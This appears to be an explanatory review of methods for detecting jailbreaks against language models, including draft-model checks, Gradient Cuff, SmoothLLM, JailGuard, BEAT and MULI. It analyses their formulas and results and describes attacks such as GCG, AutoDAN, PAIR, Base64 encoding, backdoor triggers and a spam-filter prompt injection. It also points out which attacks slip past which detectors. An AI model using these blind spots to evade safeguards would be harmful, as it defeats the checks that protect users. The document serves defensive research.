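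A malicious prompt's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models represented text similarly. To measure similarity, Angell and colleagues took 10,000 harmless prompts, found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in each model's activations, and calculated how much the two sets of neighbours overlapped. Transfer was never weak between very similar models, but it was strong for some less similar pairs and weak for others.

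A tiny draft model is probably not very similar to a target hundreds of times its size, so it is hard to predict whether jailbreaks will transfer between them. The smallest model in that study had 500 million parameters, about four times as many as OPT-125M. Angell and colleagues also found that training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests made the two more similar, and that jailbreaks written for the imitator then worked better on the original. Detection requires jailbreaks to transfer in the opposite direction, from the original to the imitator, but an operator could try training a draft model this way instead of using one off the shelf.

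There is also good evidence that many small models just answer harmful requests. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 models with up to 5 billion parameters on 70 harmful questions. In 37.3% of the models, a plainly worded question got a harmful answer more than half the time. The table shows the share of questions that got harmful answers from three sizes of SmolLM's chat version. The attack programs wrote these jailbreaks for the small models themselves, so the figures don't measure transfer:

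| Model | Plain question | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 48.6% | 40.0% | 55.7% | 1.4% |
| SmolLM-360M | 68.6% | 62.9% | 70.0% | 2.9% |
| SmolLM-1.7B | 71.4% | 68.6% | 82.9% | 24.3% |

Adding GCG's string of tokens made all three models slightly less likely to give a harmful answer. The request stays readable, so a small model can answer it and ignore the string. This could explain much of the transfer that Cai and colleagues measured with GCG. They also found that GCG's transfer rate stayed high throughout the optimisation, with no consistent rise. If the optimised string were misleading the small models, transfer would probably improve as GCG refined it. Sending the draft models the same 50 requests without a jailbreak would help to separate the two explanations.

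AutoDAN fails on the smallest models for a different reason. It evolves long, hand-written jailbreak templates, and Wang and colleagues attribute the failure of such complex prompts to the models' weak comprehension. Models that seemed to resist the prompts tended to give irrelevant answers. Across the 59 models, larger ones tended to be more vulnerable to AutoDAN, with a rank correlation of 0.44.

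The guard flags an unsafe draft whether it comes from a shared weakness or just a tendency to comply. The draft doesn't have to be useful to an attacker either. Wang and colleagues found that small models often repeat generic phrases that would be of little use to one, but a guard can still recognise these as unsafe. The cause does matter for predicting which attacks the detector will miss. If drafts are unsafe mainly because the small model reads the request and answers it, the detector will work best on attacks that leave the request easy to read, and poorly on attacks that only a more capable model can follow.

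That is a real concern for use today. The three target models that Cai and colleagues tested all date from 2024. Current models can follow much more elaborate instructions, including disguised ones, but a draft model with 135 million parameters still can't. A larger draft model would understand more of these prompts but take longer to run.

### Fewer misses, mostly on one attack

Llama Guard 2 also served as the prompt guard in the comparison, so the two detectors differ only in whether the classifier is given drafts. The draft-based detector's miss rate was on average 32.37% lower than the prompt guard's with OPT-125M as the draft model, and 28.96% lower with SmolLM-135M.

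The average combines two very different results. With OPT-125M, the reduction was 57% for GCG and 7.74% for AutoDAN. It is unclear from the wording whether these are relative reductions or differences in percentage points. If they are relative, for every 100 attacks of each type that the prompt guard missed, the draft detector missed 43 GCG attacks and 92 AutoDAN attacks. Either way, the drafts help a great deal with GCG and very little with AutoDAN, as one would expect from the transfer rates.

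The abstract mentions three attack programs, including PAIR, but the headline figure of 32.37 is exactly the average of 57 and 7.74, so it excludes PAIR. The transfer rates also cover only GCG and AutoDAN. PAIR would have been a more informative test, because it writes fluent prompts that keep more of the request's meaning than AutoDAN's long templates do. The 55.7% in the SmolLM table suggests that small models can be susceptible to PAIR, although jailbreaks written for a much larger target might work less well on them.

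The draft detector is also least necessary against GCG, since a perplexity filter can often catch that attack's gibberish. Cai and colleagues tested such a filter, and in some settings it missed fewer attacks than their own detector did. But it wrongly blocked 12% of harmless prompts, so the draft detector may still be the better choice against GCG for an operator who can't accept that many false alarms. For fluent attacks, which a perplexity filter can't catch, the measured benefit is the 7.74%.

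With OPT-125M as the draft model, the detector missed 17.38% fewer attacks on average than Llama Guard 2 did when checking the target's full answer, perhaps because 20 drafts give the guard 20 chances to flag an unsafe answer. The standard deviation of these reductions was 44.65%, too large for that average unless some were negative, so checking the full answer missed fewer attacks in at least one setting.

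### Harmless prompts with unsafe drafts

A lower miss rate means little if the detector achieves it by blocking more harmless prompts. Cai and colleagues took their harmless prompts from a collection that *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) assembled to evaluate chat models. The collection has 800 ordinary requests for help with writing, reasoning and general knowledge, and a separate set of 200 prompts about harmful topics. In the main results, the draft detector passed 98% of the harmless prompts, the same share as the prompt guard, which would make the comparison of miss rates fair.

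The results list 98% for each of the three target models. The detector classifies each prompt before the target runs, so the choice of target can't affect how many harmless prompts the detector blocks, which means the three figures aren't separate confirmations.

The paper's appendix gives a less favourable figure. Cai and colleagues vary the threshold and report that accuracy on harmless prompts reaches 95% at 0.20. Raising the threshold can only let more prompts through, so accuracy at the main threshold of 0.15 should be 95% or lower. The 98% figure seems inconsistent with this, unless the two tests differ in some other respect or "reaches 95%" loosely means "is above 95%". If the test used all 800 prompts, 98% accuracy means 16 wrongly blocked prompts, and 95% means 40.

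This discrepancy also affects the main claim. If the true figure is 95%, the draft detector raised at least two and a half times as many false alarms as the prompt guard. The prompt guard would also catch more attacks if the operator lowered its threshold until it wrongly blocked 5% of harmless prompts. At that threshold, the 7.74% improvement on AutoDAN could easily disappear, though the improvement on GCG probably wouldn't.

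Some harmless prompts also score well above zero. An accuracy of 95% at a threshold of 0.20 means that for about one ordinary prompt in twenty, more than a fifth of the drafts were unsafe or refusals. The distribution for harmless prompts therefore has a tail that crosses the threshold, though it is much thinner than the tail for jailbreaks.

The results for a threshold of zero, where a single unsafe draft blocks a prompt, support the same conclusion. As the number of drafts, b, grew from 5 to 35, the miss rate fell, but so did accuracy on harmless prompts, which means that harmless prompts sometimes produce unsafe drafts. The claim that any non-zero ratio is a strong sign of malice is therefore too strong, at least when b is large. One unsafe draft in 35 is weaker evidence than one in 5, but this rule treats them alike, so it becomes stricter as the operator draws more drafts.

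Some of these unsafe labels may be the guard's mistakes. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) compared six automatic judges with the majority verdict of three human experts on 300 pairs of prompts and answers. Llama Guard 2 agreed with the experts on 87.7% of the pairs, wrongly flagging 13.2% of the harmless pairs and missing 10.9% of the harmful ones. These pairs were difficult because two-thirds came from jailbreaks and the rest included harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Error rates on recipes and essays should be much lower.

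Sampling more drafts may not average out such mistakes, because the guard reads the same prompt with every draft. If something in the prompt triggers a false alarm, it may do so on all 20 drafts. This could also explain some of the false alarms that the draft detector shares with the prompt guard.

### Twenty drafts from one search

The ratio is harder to interpret because Cai and colleagues generated the 20 drafts with beam search. The drafts are the surviving branches of a single search, so they may share most of their words. Hugging Face's *Text generation strategies*, part of the documentation for the software library the team used, describes a separate method, diverse beam search, for users who want more varied branches.

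If the drafts resemble each other, their labels do too, and 20 labels contain less information than 20 independent ones. When every pair of labels has correlation ρ, the average of b labels is only as precise as the average of

b / (1 + (b − 1)ρ)

independent labels. Suppose for illustration that ρ is 0.5. Twenty drafts are then worth about 1.90 independent ones, and 35 drafts are worth about 1.94. The real correlation is unknown and surely differs between prompts, but at anything like this value, extra drafts would be nearly worthless for estimating the ratio.

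Beam search may also discard the unsafe answers that the detector needs to count. Suppose a draft model would give an unsafe answer in one of 20 independent samples. A search that favours probable text can drop that branch early, so the ratio is zero. The unsafe branch can also multiply until it fills most of the batch. So a ratio of 0.20 from this procedure does not mean that the model has a 20% chance of answering unsafely.

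Cai and colleagues conclude that using more drafts brings limited gains. As the number of drafts, b, rose to 35, transfer rates stayed flat or declined, and for thresholds above zero, so did the effect on miss rates and on accuracy with harmless prompts. The transfer rate should stay roughly flat, because it is an average over drafts, and an average of independent samples has the same expected value whether there are 5 or 35. More samples make the estimate more precise, which can improve a detector's decisions on individual prompts even when the average across prompts doesn't change. Correlation between the drafts may have prevented that improvement here, and independent sampling could give a different result.

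The threshold had a much larger effect. Miss rates rose with the threshold, then levelled off above about 0.5, where most drafts must be unsafe for the detector to flag a prompt. The useful thresholds are therefore low, but in that range a few labels decide the outcome, and some harmless prompts have a similar fraction of unsafe drafts.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes a related detector that gets more varied evidence by appending each of ten harmful requests in turn to the incoming prompt. It counts the categories of harm that appear in the answers and labels the prompt a jailbreak if there are at least five. The researchers chose requests that two open models, Vicuna and Mistral, would refuse on their own but answer when a known jailbreak came first.

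The model should still refuse these requests when an ordinary question comes before them, so its refusals provide a baseline for every prompt. A model that repeats one harmful answer ten times also fails to reach the count of five. The method can recognise a reusable template that unlocks many kinds of harmful answers, but some malicious prompts contain no such template, such as a plainly worded request for a bomb recipe or a jailbreak that works for only one request.

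## The case for testing how stable the model's answers are

Some detectors change the prompt slightly and check whether the answers change too. They are based on the assumption that the attacker has searched for wording that gets past the safety training, and that most similar wordings fail. A recipe question doesn't depend on its exact wording in this way, so the model should answer it with or without a typo.

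The clearest evidence for this comes from GCG's suffixes. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) report in *SmoothLLM* that these suffixes got past the safety training of Vicuna, an open chat model built on Llama 2, 98% of the time, and past Llama 2's own about half the time. Some ways of randomly changing 10% of a suffix's characters cut the success rate to below 1%. To analyse this fragility, they call a suffix k-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least k characters change and works otherwise. This sharp cutoff is a simplification, since real jailbreaks probably become less reliable gradually.

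### Refusal loss and its gradient

Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, measure stability through refusals. Their detector has the target model answer the prompt x several times, N in all. Write Yᵢ = 1 if answer i contains a stock refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and Yᵢ = 0 if it doesn't. The refusal loss is one minus the refusal rate:

f(x) = 1 − (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N) / N

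A value of 1 means the model never refused, and 0 means it always refused. Step 1 blocks the prompt if f(x) is below 0.5, which with ten answers means at least six refusals.

A successful jailbreak passes step 1 because the model mostly answers it. Step 2 therefore tests how quickly the refusal loss changes near the prompt. Text can't change by a tiny amount, but the model first turns each token into a vector of d numbers, called its embedding, and these numbers can. The detector draws a random vector u from a normal distribution, scales it by a small number μ, and adds the result to the embedding of every token. The model then answers this altered prompt N times, which gives a new refusal loss. After doing this for P random directions, the detector estimates the gradient:

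g(x) = (1/P) Σᵢ [ ( f(e(x) ⊕ μuᵢ) − f(e(x)) ) / μ ] uᵢ

Here e(x) stands for the prompt's embeddings, and ⊕ means adding the same vector to each of them. The detector estimates the gradient this way because random sampling and phrase matching rule out ordinary differentiation. The length of g(x), called the gradient norm, measures how steeply the refusal loss changes. In step 2, the detector blocks the prompt if the norm exceeds a threshold t.

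The operator uses harmless prompts to set t. Suppose there are 1,000 of them and the operator accepts a false-alarm rate of 5%, or 50 prompts. If step 1 blocks 12, step 2 may block another 38, so t is the 39th-largest gradient norm among the rest. Hu and colleagues used N = P = 10 and μ = 0.02, which can require 110 answers to check one prompt.

### A worked example

Embeddings in Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B have 4,096 entries. A random vector of that size has a length of about √4,096 = 64, and ten of them are almost perpendicular to one another. With the paper's settings, the gradient norm is therefore roughly

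320 × √(Δ₁² + Δ₂² + … + Δ₁₀²)

where Δᵢ is the change in refusal loss in direction i. Here are four invented prompts:

| Prompt | Refusal loss before | Refusal loss in the ten directions | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe question | 1.0 | 1.0 in nine, 0.9 in one | 32 |
| Fairly fragile jailbreak | 0.9 | 0.9 in five, 0.4 in five | 358 |
| Very fragile jailbreak | 1.0 | 0 in all ten | 1,012 |
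| Robust jailbreak | 1.0 | 1.0 in all ten | 0 |

Hu and colleagues list thresholds of 131 for Vicuna and 429 for Llama 2. The detector would block the fairly fragile jailbreak on Vicuna but let it through on Llama 2. On Vicuna, a single direction in which five of ten answers turn into refusals gives a norm of 160, which is enough to block a prompt. Llama 2 needs a higher threshold, presumably because it is more likely to refuse harmless prompts when their embeddings change.

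Real GCG prompts come close to the extreme case in the table. Their median gradient norm was 876 on Vicuna and 1,013 on Llama 2, which is about as high as the formula allows. (The paper prints the formula without the factor 1/P, but its norms would then be about ten times larger.)

The gradient norm also picks up sampling noise. Suppose a model refuses a harmless prompt 10% of the time, and changing the embeddings makes no difference. The number of refusals would still vary between sets of ten answers, and this variation alone would produce a typical norm of about 136, which is above Vicuna's threshold. At a constant refusal rate of 30%, the norm would be about 207. Step 2 therefore partly detects prompts that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes doesn't, whether or not small changes affect its answers. Inconsistent refusals may well be a useful warning sign, but they aren't evidence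 that the prompt works only in a narrow region. Hu and colleagues prove that the estimate becomes more reliable as N and P grow.

### What the second step adds

The malicious prompts in the tests came from 100 harmful requests, each disguised in six ways. Four of the disguises came from the attack programs GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP, a relative of PAIR that explores several rewordings at once. The fifth encoded the request in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits, and the sixth translated it into German, French, Swedish or Chinese. The benign prompts were 100 questions and instructions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Other prompts from the same site were used to set the threshold.

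| Detector | Llama 2: detected | Llama 2: false alarms | Vicuna: detected | Vicuna: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 alone | 69.8% | 1.2% | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| Both steps, 1% setting | 79.7% | 1.2% | 53.6% | 1.0% |
| Both steps, 5% setting | 88.3% | 2.2% | 74.3% | 3.4% |

The detection threshold is chosen to keep the false-alarm rate on a set of prompts at or below a limit. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors that use a model's internals, recommends reporting detection at a 1% false-alarm rate, which is closer to what a deployed system needs, and also at 5% for comparison with earlier work. Lowering the limit from 5% to 1% reduces Gradient Cuff's detection rate by about 9 percentage points on Llama 2 and 21 on Vicuna. With only 100 benign test prompts, a 1% false-alarm rate is a single prompt, so the test can't measure rates this low precisely.

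The "detected" columns also include prompts that pass both steps but that the model then refuses. Vicuna refused 23.3% of the malicious prompts without any detector, so step 1 raised the total by only about 6 points. This small gain is expected, since step 1 blocks prompts that the model would usually refuse anyway. Step 2 added another 45 points, which is most of the improvement on Vicuna.

How much it helps depends on the attack. At the 5% setting, the system stopped 89% of GCG's prompts on Vicuna, 69% of PAIR's, 57% of TAP's and 49% of AutoDAN's. In another test, at a 3.4% setting, it stopped only 24% of AutoDAN's prompts, so many of them must have had gradient norms close to the threshold. AutoDAN's long, readable templates seem to tolerate small changes better than GCG's strings do. The system stopped 84% of AutoDAN's prompts on Llama 2, but that model already resists these attacks better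 without it.

Chen, who co-wrote the Gradient Cuff paper, plots the average refusal loss around 100 benign prompts and 100 GCG prompts on Vicuna. The loss is flat and close to 1 around the benign prompts, while around the GCG prompts it peaks at the original embeddings and falls quickly in every direction. This supports the idea of a narrow region, but only for GCG, the attack most expected to show one.

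Counting refusal phrases also overstates how often the attacks succeed. By that count, the six attacks worked on undefended Vicuna 76.7% of the time. When GPT-4 judged the answers instead, the figure was 46.4%, so many of the counted successes were probably harmless or irrelevant replies. Gradient Cuff reduced the GPT-4 figure to 13.0%, which shows that it does stop harmful answers.

### The comparison with Llama Guard

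At the 5% setting, Gradient Cuff beat Llama Guard 2 on Llama 2 and did slightly worse on Vicuna. Llama Guard's false-alarm rate was 4%, a little higher than Gradient Cuff's. But Base64 has a large effect on these averages, as a recalculation without it shows:

| Share of malicious prompts stopped | Gradient Cuff | Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, all six attacks | 88.3% | 76.0% |
| Llama 2, without Base64 | 89.9% | 90.4% |
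| Vicuna, all six attacks | 74.3% | 77.3% |
| Vicuna, without Base64 | 69.2% | 82.9% |

Llama Guard stopped only 4% of the Base64 prompts aimed at Llama 2 and 49% of those aimed at Vicuna, compared with 80% and 100% for Gradient Cuff. On the other five attacks, Llama Guard matched Gradient Cuff on Llama 2 and did much better on Vicuna. Gradient Cuff's advantage is therefore that it can detect disguised prompts that Llama Guard can't decode. For Base64, an operator could decode the text before passing it to Llama Guard, which would take far less computation than sampling 110 answers.

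Tests on two other models show a similar pattern. Gradient Cuff raised the share of Base64 prompts stopped from 3% to 100% on Qwen2 7B, and from 1% to 66% on Google's Gemma 7B. For GCG prompts written against Vicuna, the share rose from 76% to 97% on Qwen2 but only from 89% to 91% on Gemma. Hu and colleagues tried no other attacks on these models, and their tests with attackers who know about the detector were also limited.

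### What later work reports

Chen compares Gradient Cuff with other defences on Vicuna, replacing the Base64 and translation attacks with a role-playing prompt and a prompt full of fake, compliant conversations. Gradient Cuff greatly reduced the attacks' success while keeping the quality of ordinary answers about the same. But it was slow, and a newer method, Token Highlighter, balanced blocking attacks and preserving answer quality similarly well with much less computation. Token Highlighter finds the tokens in the prompt that push the model most strongly towards an agreeable opening such as "Sure", then shrinks their embeddings.

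*SelfGrader* (2026), which introduces a competing detector, reports a higher false-alarm rate for Gradient Cuff. On Vicuna 13B, Gradient Cuff wrongly blocked an average of 11.08% of prompts from four harmless collections, the highest rate among the guards compared. It blocked 13.91% of AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions, and 12.40% of OR-Bench. These rates are three to four times the 3.4% that Hu and colleagues measured on the smaller Vicuna, where they used Chatbot Arena prompts both to set the threshold and to test it. A threshold set that way evidently can't be relied on to give the same false-alarm rate on prompts from other sources.

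Some comparisons also skip the calibration. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) uses Gradient Cuff as a baseline with a fixed threshold of 100. That is lower than either threshold in the Gradient Cuff paper, and less than a quarter of the one for Llama 2, so the baseline should block more prompts, both malicious and benign. Its results aren't directly comparable with those in the Gradient Cuff paper.

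### Altering the text instead of the embeddings

Only someone with access to the model's internals can change its embeddings. SmoothLLM, which came before Gradient Cuff, changes the prompt's characters instead, so it works with any model that accepts text. It makes N copies of the prompt and randomly alters a set percentage of the characters in each, by inserting characters, replacing scattered ones or replacing a continuous stretch. The target model answers every copy. A judge labels each answer as jailbroken or not, and SmoothLLM returns a randomly chosen answer from the majority. If eight of ten copies of a jailbreak draw a refusal, the user sees one of those refusals.

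Suppose that each altered copy of a jailbreak fails with probability α, independently of the others. The probability that the defence works is then

Σₜ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

where t, the number of copies that fail, runs from N/2 (rounded up) to N, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. For α = 0.8, ten copies raise the chance of stopping the attack from 80% to 99.4%. For α = 0.4, they lower it from 40% to about 37%. Voting therefore strengthens the defence against fragile jailbreaks but gives no help against jailbreaks that usually survive the alterations.

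The results are broadly consistent with this. When SmoothLLM used more than six copies of a prompt and randomly replaced characters in them, GCG's success rate fell below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. The success rate of PAIR, which rewrites the request in fluent language, only halved on Vicuna and GPT-4, but fell by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. In tests by Hu and colleagues, SmoothLLM stopped none of AutoDAN's prompts on Vicuna.

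SmoothLLM also makes ordinary answers worse, because the user gets a reply to a garbled prompt. Altering 5% of the characters, with 20 copies, lowered accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. Robey and colleagues largely avoided this by using the copies only for the vote and then answering the original prompt. As printed, their rule would release the original answer when the altered copies fail to jailbreak the model, which would let through a jailbreak that works on the original prompt but fails when the prompt is altered. They presumably meant to release the answer only when the model doesn't refuse the copies.

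*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) keeps SmoothLLM's vote but changes the prompt in ways meant to preserve its meaning. In Chen's comparison, this lowered the attacks' success rate further than Gradient Cuff did. But rewording a prompt can evidently harm answer quality as much as adding typos does. With this defense, GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answers to an older model's less than half as often.

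### Measuring how far the answers diverge

SmoothLLM sorts each answer into one of two groups, whereas *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the answers with one another. JailGuard makes eight variants of a prompt by inserting punctuation, translating the prompt into another language and back, or inserting a marker at random places. The detector inserts the marker more often in sentences with many repeated words, because jailbreak templates tend to repeat the name of a character or the rules of a game.

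The target model answers each variant, and an embedding model turns each answer into a vector. JailGuard calculates the cosine similarity Sᵢⱼ of every pair of answers, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. It then scales each answer's row of similarities so that they add up to one:

Qᵢ(k) = Sᵢₖ / (Sᵢ₁ + … + Sᵢ₈)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, compares each pair of rows:

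Dᵢⱼ = Σₖ Qᵢ(k) log( Qᵢ(k) / Qⱼ(k) )

JailGuard flags the prompt if any Dᵢⱼ reaches the threshold, which is 0.02 for text on GPT-3.5. If all eight answers have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, every divergence is about 0.001, so the prompt passes. If one of the eight is instead a refusal with a similarity of 0.1 to the others, the largest divergence is about 1.8, roughly ninety times the threshold.

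Because the method doesn't look for harmful content, it can also detect prompt injections. In one example, a hidden instruction makes a spam filter label a lottery scam "Not spam". That answer looks harmless and isn't a refusal, so neither the unsafe-response ratio nor the refusal rate would reveal the attack. But the injection fails on some variants of the input, so the answers diverge, which the method can detect.

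Because the method doesn't consider content, it could also cause false alarms. If the eight answers have a similarity of 0.6 to one another, the divergence is about 0.04, which is enough to flag the prompt. A harmless request for a short story might produce answers that different. Zhang and colleagues report an accuracy of 86.14% on text overall and just over 80% on benign prompts, so the method could wrongly flag close to one benign prompt in five. Their text collection had 6,000 benign prompts and 4,000 attacks, so a detector that flagged nothing would be 60% accurate. All the attacks had already worked on the target model, so the evaluation doesn't cover failed attempts.

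If the model refuses all eight of JailGuard's variants of a prompt, the answers are nearly identical and the divergence is close to zero, as it would be for a harmless prompt with stable answers. JailGuard therefore flags any prompt whose variants are all refused, regardless of the divergence.

### Testing the prompt with a known harmful request

The detector in *JailbreaksOverTime* that places ten harmful requests in one template also tests stability, but in the opposite sense. It keeps the jailbreak's wording fixed and checks whether the jailbreak still works when the request changes. Many attackers share templates that work with any request, so this robustness can reveal a jailbreak.

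To save computation, the detector runs only when the target's answer to the original prompt looks harmful. GPT-4o mini then separates the request from the rest of the prompt, which it does correctly 95% of the time. The detector replaces that request with each of the ten test requests in turn, and Mistral 7B answers the resulting prompts. The detector flags the original prompt if the answers contain at least five kinds of harm.

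At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the template test caught 95.9% of jailbreaks that drew a harmful answer, but only 81.5% of all attempted jailbreaks. A classifier that read only the prompt, and that the researchers retrained every week, caught 99.8%. The template test did better on GCG and AutoDAN prompts, which were missing from the classifier's training data. It caught 79% of the GCG prompts and 51% of the AutoDAN prompts that drew harmful answers, while the classifier caught 14% and 10%. Many of the template test's misses happened because GPT-4o mini couldn't separate the request from nonsensical text.

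*Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces BEAT, a detector that uses a similar test to find backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden weakness planted during a model's training so that a secret word or phrase, the trigger, switches off its refusals. BEAT takes one harmful request that the model reliably refuses and attaches the incoming prompt to it. If that prompt contains the trigger, the model stops refusing. An ordinary prompt has little effect, because the harmful request is still there.

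BEAT samples ten answers to the harmful request alone and ten to the combined text, keeping only the first ten words of each, where a refusal normally appears. After turning the answers into vectors, it calculates the earth mover's distance between the two sets. For sets of equal size, this amounts to pairing each answer in one set with an answer in the other so that the average distance is as small as possible:

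D = min over all pairings π of (1/K) Σᵢ dist(yᵢ, y′_π(i))

Here K is the number of answers in each set, y and y′ are the vectors of the two sets, and dist is one minus their cosine similarity. If all ten answers in the first set are the same refusal, and the second set has three answers identical to it and seven at a distance of 0.8 from it, then D = 0.56. BEAT flags the prompt if D exceeds a threshold set on benign prompts. BEAT can store the first set of answers and reuse it as the baseline for every prompt.

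On models with planted backdoors, the average AUROC was about 0.996, and BEAT detected every trigger at a 5% false-alarm rate in the main tests. Yi and colleagues also tried three kinds of jailbreak on Vicuna 7B, using only prompts that had worked:

| Jailbreak | AUROC | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Example conversations with harmful answers | 0.99 | 96% |
| One GCG suffix for many requests | 0.97 | 85% |
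| A separate GCG suffix for each request | 0.91 | 55% |

A suffix that works with many requests behaves like a backdoor trigger, so it also gets the model to comply with BEAT's harmful request. A suffix written for a single request often doesn't, and it can also evade the template test. But it may be easier for Gradient Cuff to detect if it depends heavily on its exact wording.

### What refusals and unsafe answers each miss

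A refusal count and an unsafe-answer count have different blind spots, which are easiest to see when the same model writes the answers for both:

| Prompt | Refusal rate | Unsafe-response ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless question, always answered | 0 | 0 |
| Jailbreak that always succeeds | 0 | 1 |
| Jailbreak that succeeds half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Jailbreak that the model always refuses | 1 | 0 |
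| Harmless question that the model always refuses | 1 | 0 |

Refusal rate can't distinguish a jailbreak that always succeeds from a harmless question, because the model never refuses it. Unsafe-response ratio has the same problem with a jailbreak that always fails, because the model never gives an unsafe answer. The draft-based detector of Cai and colleagues avoids both problems by adding refusals to unsafe answers. But neither that sum nor the two separate counts can distinguish a failed jailbreak from a harmless question that the model wrongly refuses. When the target model itself writes the answers, blocking such a question does the user little harm, because the target would have refused it anyway. A draft model, though, may refuse questions that the target would have answered, and blocking those deprives the user of an answer.

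Gradient Cuff's second step is meant to catch jailbreaks that succeed on the original prompt, but it can catch only those that start to fail after a small change. If a jailbreak still succeeds after every small change, its refusal loss stays at 1 and its gradient norm is zero, exactly as for a perfectly stable harmless prompt. The template test and BEAT are more likely to catch such a jailbreak if it also works with other requests, because the more reliably it switches off refusals, the more it changes the answers to a request that the model would otherwise refuse.

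## The case for reading token probabilities instead of whole answers

Gradient Cuff can need 110 answers to check one prompt, and the draft-based detector needs 20. Other detectors need no complete answers, because the model's probabilities for the first token determine how often each opening would appear in a large sample. If refusals usually begin with "Sorry" or "I cannot", a detector can read the probability of those openings directly.

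Reading token probabilities also avoids sampling error. Suppose a model begins its answer to a prompt with "Sorry" once in 1,000 samples on average. A set of twenty sampled answers will almost never include that opening, but the first-token probabilities give its probability, 0.001, exactly. It is still unclear whether such small probabilities differ enough between malicious and harmless prompts to be useful for detection.

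### Refusals that the model rarely writes

Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024), a different team from Gradient Cuff's, compared the two approaches in *Toxicity Detection for Free*. They sampled 100 answers from Llama 2 to each of 100 toxic and 100 benign prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages to a chatbot. The refusal rate separated the two groups with an accuracy of about 80%, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% it caught none of the toxic prompts. Llama 2 apparently refused some benign prompts every time, which gave them the highest possible score, so any threshold that caught toxic prompts would also flag these benign ones. The raw score of "I" as the first token, which usually starts a refusal, caught 31% of the toxic prompts at the same false-alarm rate. Raw scores have no maximum, so they can still rank two prompts that the model always refuses.

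Their detector, MULI, applies this idea to the whole vocabulary. For each token v, it takes the probability pᵥ that the answer starts with v and converts it to log-odds:

Lᵥ = ln( pᵥ / (1 − pᵥ) )

It then calculates a weighted sum:

score = b + Σᵥ wᵥ (Lᵥ − mᵥ) / sᵥ

Here mᵥ and sᵥ are the mean and standard deviation of that token's log-odds on the training prompts. Training on labelled prompts sets the weights wᵥ and the constant b, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero.

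When Hu and colleagues used plain probabilities instead of log-odds, detection at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 81.2% to 1.1%. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01, its log-odds increase by 2.3, although the token would still start only one answer in 100. Much of the information evidently lies in such unlikely tokens, which a detector that samples 20 answers would rarely see.

The main tests used 4,721 benign and 362 toxic prompts from ToxicChat, and 5,221 benign and 1,798 toxic prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a larger collection of chatbot conversations:

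| Share of toxic prompts detected | MULI | Llama Guard | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, 1% false alarms | 81.2% | 49.7% | 39.0% |
| ToxicChat, 0.1% false alarms | 42.5% | 5.3% | 6.1% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, 1% false alarms | 88.7% | 67.5% | 81.6% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, 0.1% false alarms | 66.9% | 7.3% | 63.7% |

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is realistic for a public service, but here it amounts to about five benign prompts, so the detection rates at that level are rough. MULI also had the advantage of training on prompts from the same collection as the test. When it trained on ToxicChat instead, its detection rate on LMSYS-Chat-1M at 0.1% false alarms fell from 66.9% to 31.3%, less than half that of OpenAI's service. When it trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M and was tested on ToxicChat, its rate fell less, from 42.5% to 33.4%, and it still easily beat both rivals. On a third collection, which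 neither version had trained on, MULI caught about 25% at the same false-alarm rate, and the other two caught about 15%.

"Toxic" is also a broader label than "malicious". Only 91 of the 362 toxic test prompts from ToxicChat were jailbreaks, so the detection rates are weak evidence of how well the method catches jailbreaks. One of the highest-scoring benign prompts was "Tell me something risque". One of the lowest-scoring toxic prompts was a request for "Walter whites recipe", a reference to a television character who makes drugs.

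Hu and colleagues attribute MULI's success to safety training. They argue that a refusal is more probable after a toxic prompt than after a benign one, even when the model ends up answering. MULI did work better with models that were more resistant to jailbreaks. At a 1% false-alarm rate on ToxicChat, it caught 82% of toxic prompts with Llama 2 7B, 77% with Vicuna 7B and 51% with the much smaller TinyLlama.

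But it also caught 41% with GPT-2, slightly more than OpenAI's moderation service did. GPT-2 never had safety training and has not learned to refuse, so its first-token probabilities must reflect something else about the prompt, such as its topic or tone. The weights also suggest that refusal is only part of the explanation. In the version trained on all of ToxicChat's training prompts, "Cannot" and "Unable" were among the strongest signs of a toxic prompt, but "Sorry" had a weight close to zero.

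MULI is closely related to an activation probe, since a model's raw token scores are a linear function of its final activations. It very likely shares the probes' difficulties with unfamiliar datasets. It is also sensitive to changes in the model. Compressing Llama 2 7B to save memory reduced the share of malicious prompts MULI detected, at a 0.1% false alarm rate, from 43.9% to 18.2%.

### The spread of the probabilities

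*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPD, a detector that, unlike MULI, ignores which tokens are likely and uses only how the probability is spread among them. SPD takes the 50 highest probabilities at each of the first five token positions in the answer and records their negative logarithms, which gives 250 numbers. A support vector machine, a classifier that can draw curved boundaries, then uses these numbers to label the prompt.

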